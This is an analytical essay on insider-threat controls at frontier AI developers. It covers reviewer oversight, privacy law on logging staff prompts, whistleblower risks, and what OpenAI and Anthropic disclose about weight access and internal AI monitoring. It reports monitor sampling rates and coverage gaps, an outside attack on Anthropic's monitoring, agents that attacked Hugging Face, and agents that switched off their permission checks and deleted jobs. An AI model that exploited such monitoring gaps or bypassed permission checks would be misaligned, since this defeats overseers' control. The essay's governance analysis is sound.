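Reviewers can read some of the most sensitive records in the company. A reviewer might look up a former partner's requests, dismiss a flag about a friend or sell what the logs contain. Read-only access, another option in NIST's catalogue, stops reviewers from deleting evidence. The log keepers can record every search the reviewers make and send a sample to the internal audit department, much as the Justice Department sampled the NSA's searches.

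The company should assign flags to reviewers at random and have a second reviewer reread a tenth of the closed cases without seeing the first verdict. It should often change which reviewers are paired. At the invented developer, where five reviewers read 200 flags a day, the rereading adds 20 flags a day, or half of one reviewer's day.

The reviewers' findings must reach people outside management without management rewriting them. The NSA audit is a useful precedent. The DoD Inspector General had written that the agency was more concerned with taking an action than with assessing specific risks, according to the agency's own deputy chief information officer. The agency's technology director asked for softer words, such as "tactical" or a "sense of urgency". The auditors agreed that the circumstances had been urgent, but they left the sentence unchanged and printed the agency's comments in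 the report. A developer could likewise let executives add their comments to a report but not edit its findings.

Executives could also keep a report secret, so the reviewers should send it to management and an outside recipient at the same time. Full publication would be unwise because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, details of safeguards against insiders could help malicious insiders get around them. They recommend giving those details to regulators in a confidential annex.

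Even an honest report may reveal little about how good the reviewers are. Officials told the House Intelligence Committee in 2013 that nobody had ever found an intentional violation of the court orders on call records. There may have been none, or the reviews may have been unable to detect them. An organisation can tell which is true only if it plants violations and measures how often its reviewers catch them.

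To plant a test event, a tester could use a test account to request a file that looks like model weights but contains random numbers. The tester should actually carry out the action rather than write a false log entry, because a log with invented entries is poor evidence. Beforehand, the tester should list the planned events and give a hash of the list to someone outside the company. Otherwise a real thief could later claim to have been taking part in a test, and a friendly manager could confirm it.

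If the tester plants 20 events in a quarter and the reviewers catch 16, their estimated detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Several quarters of tests would narrow that range. The results can also expose a bad reviewer. Each of the five would receive about four planted events. An honest reviewer who misses 30% of cases would miss all four less than 1% of the time, so a reviewer who did would deserve a closer look.

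A reviewer who covers up only for friends or executives would pass this test if the planted events always involved accounts the reviewer didn't know. Some events should therefore appear under the names of real, consenting staff of every rank. If the chief executive agrees, testers could also send administrators an urgent order in the chief executive's name to pause logging, and count how many refuse and report it.

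### The objection that every chain ends in trusted people

Bob Litt, of the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, told the same hearing that the NSA's process did not simply rely on trusting individuals to obey the rules. He pointed to layers of oversight inside the agency, at two other government bodies, in a court and in Congress. But that oversight covered how analysts used surveillance data, and Snowden was an administrator. A sceptic could add that somebody has to run the systems the overseers rely on, and that the person who keeps the tester's sealed list could be corrupt too.

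No arrangement removes the need for trust, but a better one requires more people to fail together and makes them more likely to leave evidence. In the earlier calculation, dividing the administrators' powers among the same 12 people reduced the chance of concealed misuse from 11% to 0.3%.

That calculation assumed the failures were unrelated, and inside one company they may not be. The administrators, log keepers and reviewers all work for the company and may own its shares. If they all believe a rival is about to overtake it, a single appeal from the chief executive might persuade most of them to suspend a rule. A fifth internal group would be open to the same appeal, would give more people access to sensitive records, and could make everyone a little less careful, as happened when nurses shared a check. Once the main powers are separate, the company would gain more from one capable checker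 it cannot dismiss than from another layer of employees.

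## Employee privacy and the limits on monitoring staff

The log used to detect the biologist's question about a hospital network also records everything else employees ask the model, including much that the company has no legitimate reason to know. European law limits how much of this an employer may collect and read, while American law gives employers much more freedom. The harder problem is political, because leaders could use a record of what staff ask and write to identify their critics.

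### What a prompt log reveals

People use a work chatbot for private matters, just as they use work email. An employee might paste in a blood test result, ask about parental leave, draft a complaint about a manager or get help with a union leaflet. Some will use it to write to a lawyer or a journalist. If each of the hypothetical developer's 3,000 staff makes one such request a month, a year's log will contain 36,000 of them, each linked to a name.

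In some ways the log reveals more than a mailbox. If an employee writes an angry letter to the board, asks the model to soften it and then decides not to send it, the log still contains every version. The log can also include messages from people who may never have used the model, because an agent that summarises an employee's inbox copies messages from colleagues and outsiders into its requests. Even without the text, a list of the files an agent opened can reveal a lot if one of them is called "grievance draft".

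### The tests in Europe and the UK

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic employ people in both the UK and the EU. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version the UK kept after Brexit require employers to have a legal basis for collecting personal data. *Employment practices and data protection* (2023), from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how this applies at work. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because employees can seldom refuse freely. A developer would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests", which depends on whether the monitoring has a legitimate purpose, whether it is necessary for that purpose, and whether the employees' interests outweigh the developer's.

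Preventing theft and misuse of a dangerous model easily meets the first test. Necessity is harder to show, because the employer must choose the least intrusive method that works. The ICO considers it difficult to justify reading the content of emails and messages if traffic data would do. Employers must assess the privacy risks before they monitor messages, and must warn staff in advance if they may read them. They need a further legal condition to collect information about health, union membership and other sensitive matters, even if they are likely to collect it only by accident. The ICO wrote these rules with email and workplace chat in mind, but the same reasoning applies to prompts.

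The ICO also forbids keeping information "just in case" it proves useful. That rule conflicts with the main reason for logging full text, which is to search it later for unforeseen misuse. A developer could reduce the conflict by stating a narrower purpose, such as investigating theft or misuse of restricted models, and setting a deletion date.

The ICO was still publishing this guidance in July 2026, after the data-protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had come into force. That act loosened the rules on automated decisions by replacing a ban that had exceptions with a right to challenge such decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. An employee could therefore contest a classifier's automatic decision to cut off their access. Adding a human reviewer helps only if that person really weighs the evidence, which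 is hard for someone who reads 40 flags a day.

In the leading European case, a Romanian company dismissed Bogdan Bărbulescu for private use of a work messaging account. The company had monitored the account and produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his family. The European Court of Human Rights found, by eleven votes to six, a breach of his right to private life (*Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017).

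The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) does not ban monitoring, but it lists what national courts must examine. They must ask whether the employer gave clear notice beforehand, how much it monitored and for how long, how many people saw the results, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and whether the employer used the results for the purpose it had declared. Monitoring the content of messages needs a stronger reason than monitoring their flow (who wrote to whom and when). Above all, an employer should not be able to read the content unless it has warned the employee that it might.

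Regulators enforce these principles with fines. In December 2023 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's warehouse company €32 million over the scanners that track its workers. Two years later France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million (PPC Land, *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*). The court accepted three of the disputed measurements, including one that records when a scanner has been idle for more than ten minutes, because each covered a narrow situation. But it found that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every measurement for 31 days.

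A developer that wants to keep prompts for several months therefore has to justify the period. Security is a better reason than warehouse planning, because problems can come to light late, as the gap in Anthropic's contractor filters did. The developer should still justify each kind of record separately, since the case for keeping a grant number is much stronger than the case for keeping a chat about parental leave.

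Smaller companies face penalties too. The CNIL fined a French real estate company €40,000 for disproportionately monitoring employees through software on their computers, according to Arthur Cox's *Employee Monitoring at Work* (2025). NJORD Law Firm's *The Danish Data Protection Agency Steps Up Supervision of Employee Monitoring* reports that the Danish regulator is paying particular attention in 2026 to new monitoring technologies, including access logs and AI-based tools.

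German employees can also have a say through a works council, which the staff of a workplace elect. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it almost certainly covers prompt logs. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. A developer with a works council in Munich may therefore have to negotiate who can read the logs and for what reasons.

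### The tests in the United States

American federal law is much less strict. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages and opening stored ones, but it makes exceptions for consent and for the provider of the service. A developer runs the model its staff use and can require them to accept logging first, so the act is unlikely to prevent it from logging their prompts.

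Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use to tell new employees in writing, obtain an acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. The penalty is $500 for a first violation and $3,000 for the third and later ones. The law does not limit how much an employer may collect once it has given notice.

California goes further than this. Since January 2023, its Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger businesses, who can ask their employer to disclose, correct or delete the data it holds about them. Collection must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, a test similar to the European one. The employer can refuse to delete records it needs for security, so the biologist could not use the act to have the hospital question deleted.

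Federal labor law protects employees who organise a union or discuss working conditions with coworkers, and the National Labor Relations Board has long treated spying on such activity as illegal. In October 2022 the board's general counsel, who acts as its prosecutor, proposed that monitoring also be presumed illegal if, taken as a whole, it tended to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. The acting general counsel withdrew the proposal in February 2025. The ban on spying remains, but a general-purpose log that happens to capture union messages is harder to challenge than it would have been under the proposal.

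### Three ways to log

A developer could log the full text of everyone's requests, log it only for its most dangerous models, or keep metadata for everyone and seal the text until there is cause to open it. The table uses the same reviewers and error rates as the earlier example of a hypothetical developer, and assumes 250 working days a year and, for the third option, five unsealed conversations a month.

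| Design | Misuse it can reveal | Flagged conversations that reviewers read in a year, nearly all innocent | Position under European law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text for everyone | Any kind, if a reviewer gets to the flag | About 50,000 | Hard to justify, since most staff use is low-risk |
| Full text for the helpful-only version | Misuse of that version | About 5,000 | Easiest to defend |
| Metadata for everyone, with text sealed | Misuse that shows in the metadata or that someone reports | About 60 | Defensible with clear notice and a strict test for opening |

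The first design would capture the most personal material, and very little of it would concern misuse. The design would probably be lawful in most of the United States with proper notice. In Europe, the developer would have to explain why it needs to read requests from employees such as the sales team when a narrower log would cover the models it is worried about.

The second design is easier to defend because the risk is higher, only 40 people are involved and each has stated a purpose for the session. The company can tell these staff plainly that reviewers may read everything they type into the helpful-only version, and they can ask private questions elsewhere.

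Under the third design, the company would usually miss the biologist's hospital question if it went to the ordinary model, because one more request at 10:42 looks like any other. A classifier could scan each text as it arrives, record a score for a few listed dangers and then seal the text. This scan is itself content monitoring, so staff should know about it. Because nearly every flag would be false, the company would need stronger evidence than a high score to unseal a conversation, such as a tip from outside or a match with suspicious activity in another system.

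Metadata also needs protection. In 2026 the District Court of The Hague overturned the dismissal of a man whose employer had secretly checked his login and logout times to see whether he worked his hours, according to act legal's *Covert Monitoring of Employees Can Prove Costly for Employers*. The court held that the investigation had breached the GDPR. Employers also have reasons to reuse records of AI use. The consulting firm Accenture tracks senior employees' weekly log-ins to AI tools when considering promotions, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage*. A developer that used its security log this way would probably break its promise to staff, and in Europe it would probably also break the law.

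The best choice is to combine the second and third designs, keeping readable text for restricted models and sealed text for everything else. The company would then miss some misuse of ordinary models that the first design might have caught, but the loss is smaller than it appears because reviewers could not read most of the flags under the first design anyway. When a sealed text reaches its deletion date, the company can destroy the key without breaking the log.

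### Whether monitoring makes people behave better

Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming told Brink News that he had found a strong correlation between monitoring and employee deviance, which ranges from theft and sabotage to turning up late. He attributes it to monitored employees feeling less responsible for their own conduct. Causation could also run the other way, if employers watch unruly staff more closely.

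A meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, found that monitored workers were slightly more stressed, slightly less satisfied and slightly more prone to counterproductive behaviour, and performed no better. A second meta-analysis, by Ravid and colleagues (2022), also found no improvement in performance, but workers had better attitudes where monitoring was open and less invasive.

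Monitoring can also put off recruits. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes research in which people were less willing to join a heavily monitored company and thought it less ethical. The usual justifications did not change their ethical judgement. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that, in a survey for the ICO, fewer than one in five people said they would be comfortable taking a job if they knew the employer would monitor them. But reactions depend on what is monitored. Personnel Today reported that 83% of people found monitoring of personal devices intrusive, against 47% for monitoring of timekeeping and access.

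Most of this research concerns employers who track performance in ordinary jobs, and it measures mostly minor rule-breaking. It provides little evidence on whether logs deter theft of model weights, which is too rare to study in this way. Preventing one theft would be worth a few more late arrivals. A developer has more reason to worry that distrustful staff will stop admitting mistakes or move their work to private accounts with outside chatbots, where the company has no record of it.

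### Logs as a weapon against dissenters

The political objection to usage logs is that they could help leaders do what the controls are meant to prevent. Forethought fears that a few leaders could use AI to seize power, and one of the main obstacles is an employee who notices and tells someone. A log of what employees read, ask and draft helps leaders find that employee first. They could look for people who asked the model how to report a safety violation, or for the few who opened a test report before it appeared in the press. They would not need to punish many people, because staff who believe that the company searches the log for critics may stop discussing concerns in writing.

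AI greatly reduces the labor needed to search employees' messages. Reading thousands of people's messages once took a large team, which leaders had to recruit and trust. A model with access to the archive can do it in an afternoon, without staff who might object.

One report describes a developer doing something similar. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to hunt for leakers. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the staff give the text to the model, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It then suggests files or channels that contained the information and lists who had access to them.

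The report relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the tool has identified anyone. It also concerns messages and documents, not staff prompts to a model, so it does not confirm that any developer has used prompt logs against a whistleblower. It does suggest that a developer already has the means and motive to search employees' records for the source of a news story, and adding prompts to that search would be a small change.

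Companies have a legitimate interest in finding some leakers. An engineer who sells training secrets to a rival does real damage, and a careless disclosure of how the weights are protected could too. But whistleblowers leave much the same traces as people who sell secrets. Both open confidential files they do not need that day and send something outside the company. If the stated purpose of the log is to detect "insider threats", that purpose covers looking for both.

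### What SB 53 protects

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, bars frontier developers from using any policy or contract to stop "covered employees" from reporting certain dangers, and from retaliating against those who do (California Legislature, 2025, *California § 1107.1*). The law covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

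Under SB 53, covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this group could be a small safety team or a substantial share of the company, and that a court may have to decide. Other employees are still protected when they report violations of law, including violations of SB 53. Contractors generally have no protection, although they often do some of the most relevant work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

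Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and give officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If the report accuses an officer or director, the law does not require the company to share it with that person.

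The gaps matter most for the dangers Forethought describes. A "catastrophic risk" must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition excludes a cyberattack of any size if a person directs the model to carry it out. An employee who learned that the chief executive was preparing such an attack would have to rely on the rules about reporting illegal acts. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the exclusion of lawful federal activity, which can still be dangerous.

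California can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because the employee can seek damages and an injunction, and the burden of proof can shift to the company. Any injunction stays in force during an appeal.

### Designing the log so that it cannot be turned on staff

The first reply to the political objection is to write a narrow purpose into the software as well as the policy. The search tool could require a case number and one of a few permitted grounds, such as theft of weights or misuse of a restricted model. Finding the source of a news story would not be a permitted ground. The ICO gives the similar example of a server room whose swipe-card records are used only to investigate theft or tampering. A leader could still describe a critic as a suspected thief, so someone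 has to check the claim.

Two people should therefore have to agree before anyone opens a sealed text, and at least one should be outside management's control, such as a works-council member or a lawyer the board appoints. They would review the evidence and release one conversation, not the employee's whole history. The system would record the search, and the company would tell the employee about it once this could no longer harm the investigation. The record could also help an employee who was dismissed after reporting a safety problem, for example by showing a court that a manager had the employee's prompts opened a week after the report.

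The reporting channel has to be separate from the systems the company logs. An anonymous form gives staff little anonymity if they open it through the company login or write the report with the company's chatbot. An outside provider could run a form that works on personal phones, and the company should warn staff not to draft reports with its own models. Even then, a report's contents can identify its author. Only 40 people use the helpful-only version, and access records might show that just three of them had seen a particular test. Whoever handles the reports should have no access to those records, and the approvers should refuse to unseal anything to identify a report's author.

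The same test for opening a text should also apply to executives. Logging their use is not enough if only they can order a search, so they should not be able to start one or see its results before the investigators have finished. A large developer could put this rule in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. Breaking the framework violates the law, so any employee, "covered" or not, would then probably be legally protected if they told the attorney general that an executive had been exempted.

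## What frontier developers have disclosed, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they restrict their own staff's access to model weights. They have disclosed much less about how they record what staff ask the models. The evidence is spread across blog posts, safety policies and risk reports. The date of each statement matters because a company may be describing what it does, what it plans to do, or what it promised under a policy it has since replaced.

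### Early promises about model weights

In July 2023, seven American companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One commitment was to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. A larger group, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

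The only insider risk the promise covers is theft. A company could keep it without recording any prompts. The promise also sets no standard, so almost any spending on security would count.

OpenAI's February 2025 progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, mentions significant investments in such safeguards but gives no amounts. OpenAI also listed compartmentalization, which means letting each group see only its own part of sensitive information, among its ways of limiting the risks of possessing a dangerous model. It did not name the projects it had closed off or say how many people could see them.

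### OpenAI's AccessManager

The fullest account of OpenAI's internal permissions is its *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024), which describes the supercomputers on which the company trains its models. An employee who needs a sensitive resource requests access through AccessManager, which sends the request to the approvers named in that resource's policy. Policies vary in strictness, and access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one person. Grants for sensitive resources expire unless renewed.

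OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to the service. When an employee searched for a resource, the model suggested a role that gave access to it, so that people would not ask for broad roles when they could not find the narrow one. A person checked the suggestion before it took effect.

OpenAI's system grants just-in-time access, with a multi-party rule for the most valuable files. The company did not disclose how many approvers a request needs, who picks them or how long a grant lasts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a requester could choose a friend as approver.

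Policies on OpenAI's cluster check each job's privileges and network access before it starts, but OpenAI described no limit on job size. Several people must also approve code before it joins the branch that OpenAI deploys. That rule covers the software that runs the research machines, and OpenAI did not extend it to the system prompts or weights of its public products.

OpenAI allowed exceptions where research needed them, with other controls to compensate. It withheld all details of how it detects intruders.

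The post described the controls in place in 2024. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that it had reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges and was improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. The expiring grants of 2024 had evidently left a fair amount of standing access in place. This is consistent with the earlier post, which claimed expiry only for sensitive resources.

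### What OpenAI's 2026 framework covers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as multi-party approval and detailed logging. Multi-party approval for weights has appeared in OpenAI's public documents for about two years.

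The OpenAI passage that comes closest to addressing staff queries is about "interface access" to unreleased models, which apparently means using a model through a program without holding its weights. OpenAI restricts this access to authorized personnel, regularly reviews the access controls, limits how fast people can send requests and may monitor it.

The sentence on logging is weaker. OpenAI writes that the provisioning of access, meaning the granting of it, "may be monitored and logged". A log of grants would show that the biologist at the invented developer received the helpful-only model at nine o'clock, but not that the biologist later asked it about a hospital's network. The word "may" also leaves OpenAI free to keep no such log. The monitoring of interface access might include the text of requests, but the wording does not commit OpenAI to that.

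The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that result from circumventing oversight. In the Californian law behind this wording, the model does the circumventing, so the framework's coverage of internal use would seem to exclude an employee who gets an obedient internal model to plan a cyberattack. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors and monitors for anomalous activity, which could still catch such a person. The company calls its list of measures non-exhaustive, so it may do more than it has published.

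### The insiders Anthropic left out

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding descriptions of its future safeguards, according to the update log for its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). It intended to remove lasting, high-privilege access to model weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a justification, confirm the request with a hardware device and get another employee's approval. Researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly. The company also planned to centralise its security logs and plant fake weights as bait.

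In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections, which it uses for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. *Activating ASL-3 protections* reports more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights, a rule that had until then been a plan rather than a stated practice.

Earlier the same month, Anthropic had narrowed the list of people these protections were meant to stop. Its policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The version that took effect on May 14 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

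The change was larger than it sounds, because the policy defined a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill. The term covered anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The policy still promised robust controls against other employees, but not against these insiders, who are the same people the two-party rule applies to.

The two positions are compatible. The rule makes theft harder for a researcher with access, while the exclusion means Anthropic does not claim that its controls as a whole would stop that researcher. But someone who read only the announcement could easily assume a protection that Anthropic disclaims in its policy.

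*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of Anthropic's report, reports that sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack are still out of scope. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher bar of defending against them. Its report lists ten controls on weights, among them two-party approval, limits on outgoing data and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six, so the public cannot tell whether the two-party rule has an exception.

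### How much internal use Anthropic checks

The August report also gives unusually specific figures on internal monitoring. Anthropic uses AI models as offline monitors, which read internal traffic afterward instead of blocking it. According to rud.is, the share they read depends on where the traffic comes from.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent programs | The output | All |
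| Outputs with extended reasoning that involve tools | The output | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | The prompt and the output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic that involves tools | The prompt and the output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The prompt and the output | 0.02%, not consistently |

If the biologist worked at Anthropic and typed the hospital question into an ordinary chat, the question would probably fall into the last row. The chance that a monitor read it would be about 1 in 5,000. If an agent sent 50 requests through the less common tool route, the chance that a monitor read at least one would be about 10%.

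A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers who study how to keep misbehaving models under control. The five reviewers at the invented developer read about 1,000 flags a week. Unlike those reviewers, Anthropic's researchers are looking for signs that a model is acting against the company, because the monitoring is part of Anthropic's case that its models are not doing so. They might not be suspicious of a transcript in which a model does what a dishonest employee asks.

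These rates cover only what Anthropic checks, and it may store far more. Stored records have proved useful. According to thezvi, Anthropic's monitors missed that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and the company found out only when it carried out a large retrospective review of the stored transcripts.

Anthropic concedes that its monitoring does not cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. The company sensibly gives the specifics only in the unredacted report, to keep them out of search engines and training data.

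### One employee whose use left no record

According to rud.is, the August report describes a case in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs.

Anthropic found out about the deletions only because jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping their permission checks. When the report came out, offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

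The deletion appears to have been an accident, but deliberate misuse of the cluster by an employee would also have gone unrecorded. Theft would have been harder to notice than deletion, because the original stays in place. The case also shows that a company's general description of its monitoring can be accurate even if some staff are not monitored. It would therefore be more useful for companies to publish the number of staff whose activity is not logged than another list of controls.

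In an April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. The figures in the August report run only to mid-July. On August 31, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that offline monitoring now covered most other forms of agent use inside the company, and that Anthropic was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The sampling rates in the table may therefore be out of date, though covering a form of use does not mean reading all of it.

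### The "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic plans to create central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027. In its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) calls this moving toward an "eyes on everything" state. AI systems would search the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. Anthropic says the aims include preventing theft and sabotage, and ensuring that nobody has manipulated a model's training.

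If Anthropic achieves this, it will have something close to the combined log that reviewers at the invented developer need. The goal and the date were on its roadmap in May, and Anthropic left both unchanged in its October update, less than three months before the deadline.

Anthropic's record on such deadlines is fairly good. It finished one goal, on testing its safeguards against misuse, almost three months early. It moved the deadline for a prototype of a highly secure research environment from May to the end of September, then reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of that goal. It could report the same for the "eyes on everything" goal, which requires only "moving toward" the target and lets Anthropic decide which activities are critical. The published goal also leaves open who may search the records and whether those records will cover the company's leaders.

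Until October 2026, the roadmap also included a commitment to audit the alignment of models used for large-scale autonomous research. Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before the audit is complete, if the company finishes the audit and seeks a second approval within a reasonable time. In effect, one officer could let staff start using a model that the company had not fully checked. Anthropic retired the goal on October 19 while it reconsiders its alignment goals, so the statement describes past practice.

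### Computing jobs that stopped for review

Neither company has described a standing rule requiring staff to get approval for jobs above a certain size, but in the summer of 2026 both stopped large amounts of work and let it resume only after checks.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume. Jobs involving Astra or its hacking models had to meet the strictest requirements, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to Anthropic, some training environments were still closed at the end of August, awaiting manual review.

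These reviews show that a frontier developer can delay computing jobs for safety reasons and tolerate the delay. The reviews checked whether the environment could contain the model. An approval rule for staff would also cover who owns the job and what it is for. Both kinds of check can use the same mechanism to stop a job, so the added checks would be a small burden compared with the weeks of training both companies gave up.

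### The two companies side by side

The table sorts the statements by the kind of control. "Practice" means that the company described the control as working on the date given.

| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Logging what staff ask | Practice, May 2026: access to unreleased models is restricted and subject to monitoring, and the granting of access "may" be logged | Practice, July 2026: automated checks on a share of internal traffic, with some staff outside them. Plan: central records by January 2027 |
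| Access to weights | Practice, June 2024 and May 2026: multi-party approval, with expiring grants in the 2024 account | Practice since May 2025: two-party authorization. Insiders who can obtain access are out of scope |
| Large computing jobs | Practice, June 2024: checks on privileges and network access. August 2026: one-off review of paused jobs | August 2026: one-off review of high-risk training. The planned central records may cover jobs |
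| Changes to deployed systems | Practice, June 2024: multi-party approval for infrastructure code | Plan, October 2024: compulsory review of production code. Prototype, October 2026: a check on which weights produced an answer |
| Outside verification | Practice, May 2026: security audits, certification and penetration tests | February to March 2026: an outside tester attacked the monitoring system. Outside review of part of one risk report |

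Anthropic and OpenAI are most definite about model weights. They use roughly the same rule and have repeated it in several documents. Their disclosures about staff queries are weaker, and they are hard to compare because Anthropic published rates and failures while OpenAI published a list of measures. Ranking the companies by known failures would put Anthropic last because it was more open. thezvi criticized much of the August report but still thought better of Anthropic for publishing it, assuming the company had not left out the worst.

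On changes to running services, Google has also described its launch check and xAI has promised stricter review of prompts, as discussed earlier.

### RAND's levels and outside judgements

Outside assessments of AI security often use the five security levels RAND set out in 2024. Each level describes the attackers a company could probably stop from stealing its model weights.

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
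|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations |

Anthropic has not claimed that its ASL-3 standard meets all of RAND's level 3, despite the similar names. Both cover organised criminals, but ASL-3 leaves out insiders who can get access to the weights. The SL5 draft, which earlier sections drew on for two-person rules, aims two levels higher than RAND's level 3.

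Experts have been pessimistic for some time. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the write-up of a 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the research group Palisade Research, takes its title from his conclusion. A summary posted under the talk suggests that a partnership between government and industry may be the best way forward. The talk predates the ASL-3 protections and many later changes, so it is weak evidence about security today. Anthropic's own statement from August 2026 is better evidence, because companies have an incentive to overstate their security, yet Anthropic wrote that neither it nor any competitor could reliably stop a sophisticated insider or a state with new methods.

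Even these judgements concern theft. RAND's scale doesn't measure whether a company records what its staff ask or prevents its chief executive from using a model in secret. A developer could reach level 5 for protection against foreign spies and still let a few leaders use its best model without a log.

Outside checks have similar limits. OpenAI's security audits and ISO 27001 certification test whether the company manages information security systematically. An auditor can approve a good process for granting access without asking whether anyone reads staff prompts.

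For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received a confidential supplement to Anthropic's February 2026 report. The supplement included an internal review and some of Anthropic's monitoring results. METR's review covered how far AI might speed up AI research, not staff access, but it suggests that a developer can show an outsider sensitive evidence without publishing it.

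The most relevant check was a smaller exercise that tested whether monitoring works, which no certificate in the table does. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to rud.is. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time of the August report. Three weeks of one person's work is a small test of a system meant to monitor a whole company, and the weaknesses found suggest that a longer exercise would find more.

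### Why companies write about theft and not about prompts

Companies' self-interest explains much of the emphasis on weight theft. A stolen model does serious commercial damage, and the company cannot get it back. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes weights as files that must be online to be useful and are therefore exposed to theft. An employee's misuse of a model may do great harm to the public but little to the company, at least until someone discovers it. Customers and governments also ask about theft, and the 2023 commitments to the White House specifically mentioned weights.

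Developers organized their safety policies around particular dangers and listed controls for each. Anthropic's August report has threat models for misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's framework covers hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Misuse by a company's own staff could involve any of these dangers but has no section of its own, so developers don't have to explain publicly how they would detect it. Theft of model weights fits this structure more easily, because a thief could use the model without any of the safeguards described elsewhere in the policy.

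The companies cite the need for secrecy. OpenAI withholds its detection methods, and Delaney and colleagues, who want much more reporting, would still send most information about insider threats to regulators in confidence. The need for secrecy justifies hiding how a classifier works or which accounts it watches, but it hardly justifies hiding whether the company logs its executives, how many employees are not logged or how many people can switch logging off. A dishonest employee may already know some of these facts. Anthropic published its sampling rates, which are arguably more useful to a wrongdoer than any of these facts, and evidently judged that the benefit outweighed the risk.

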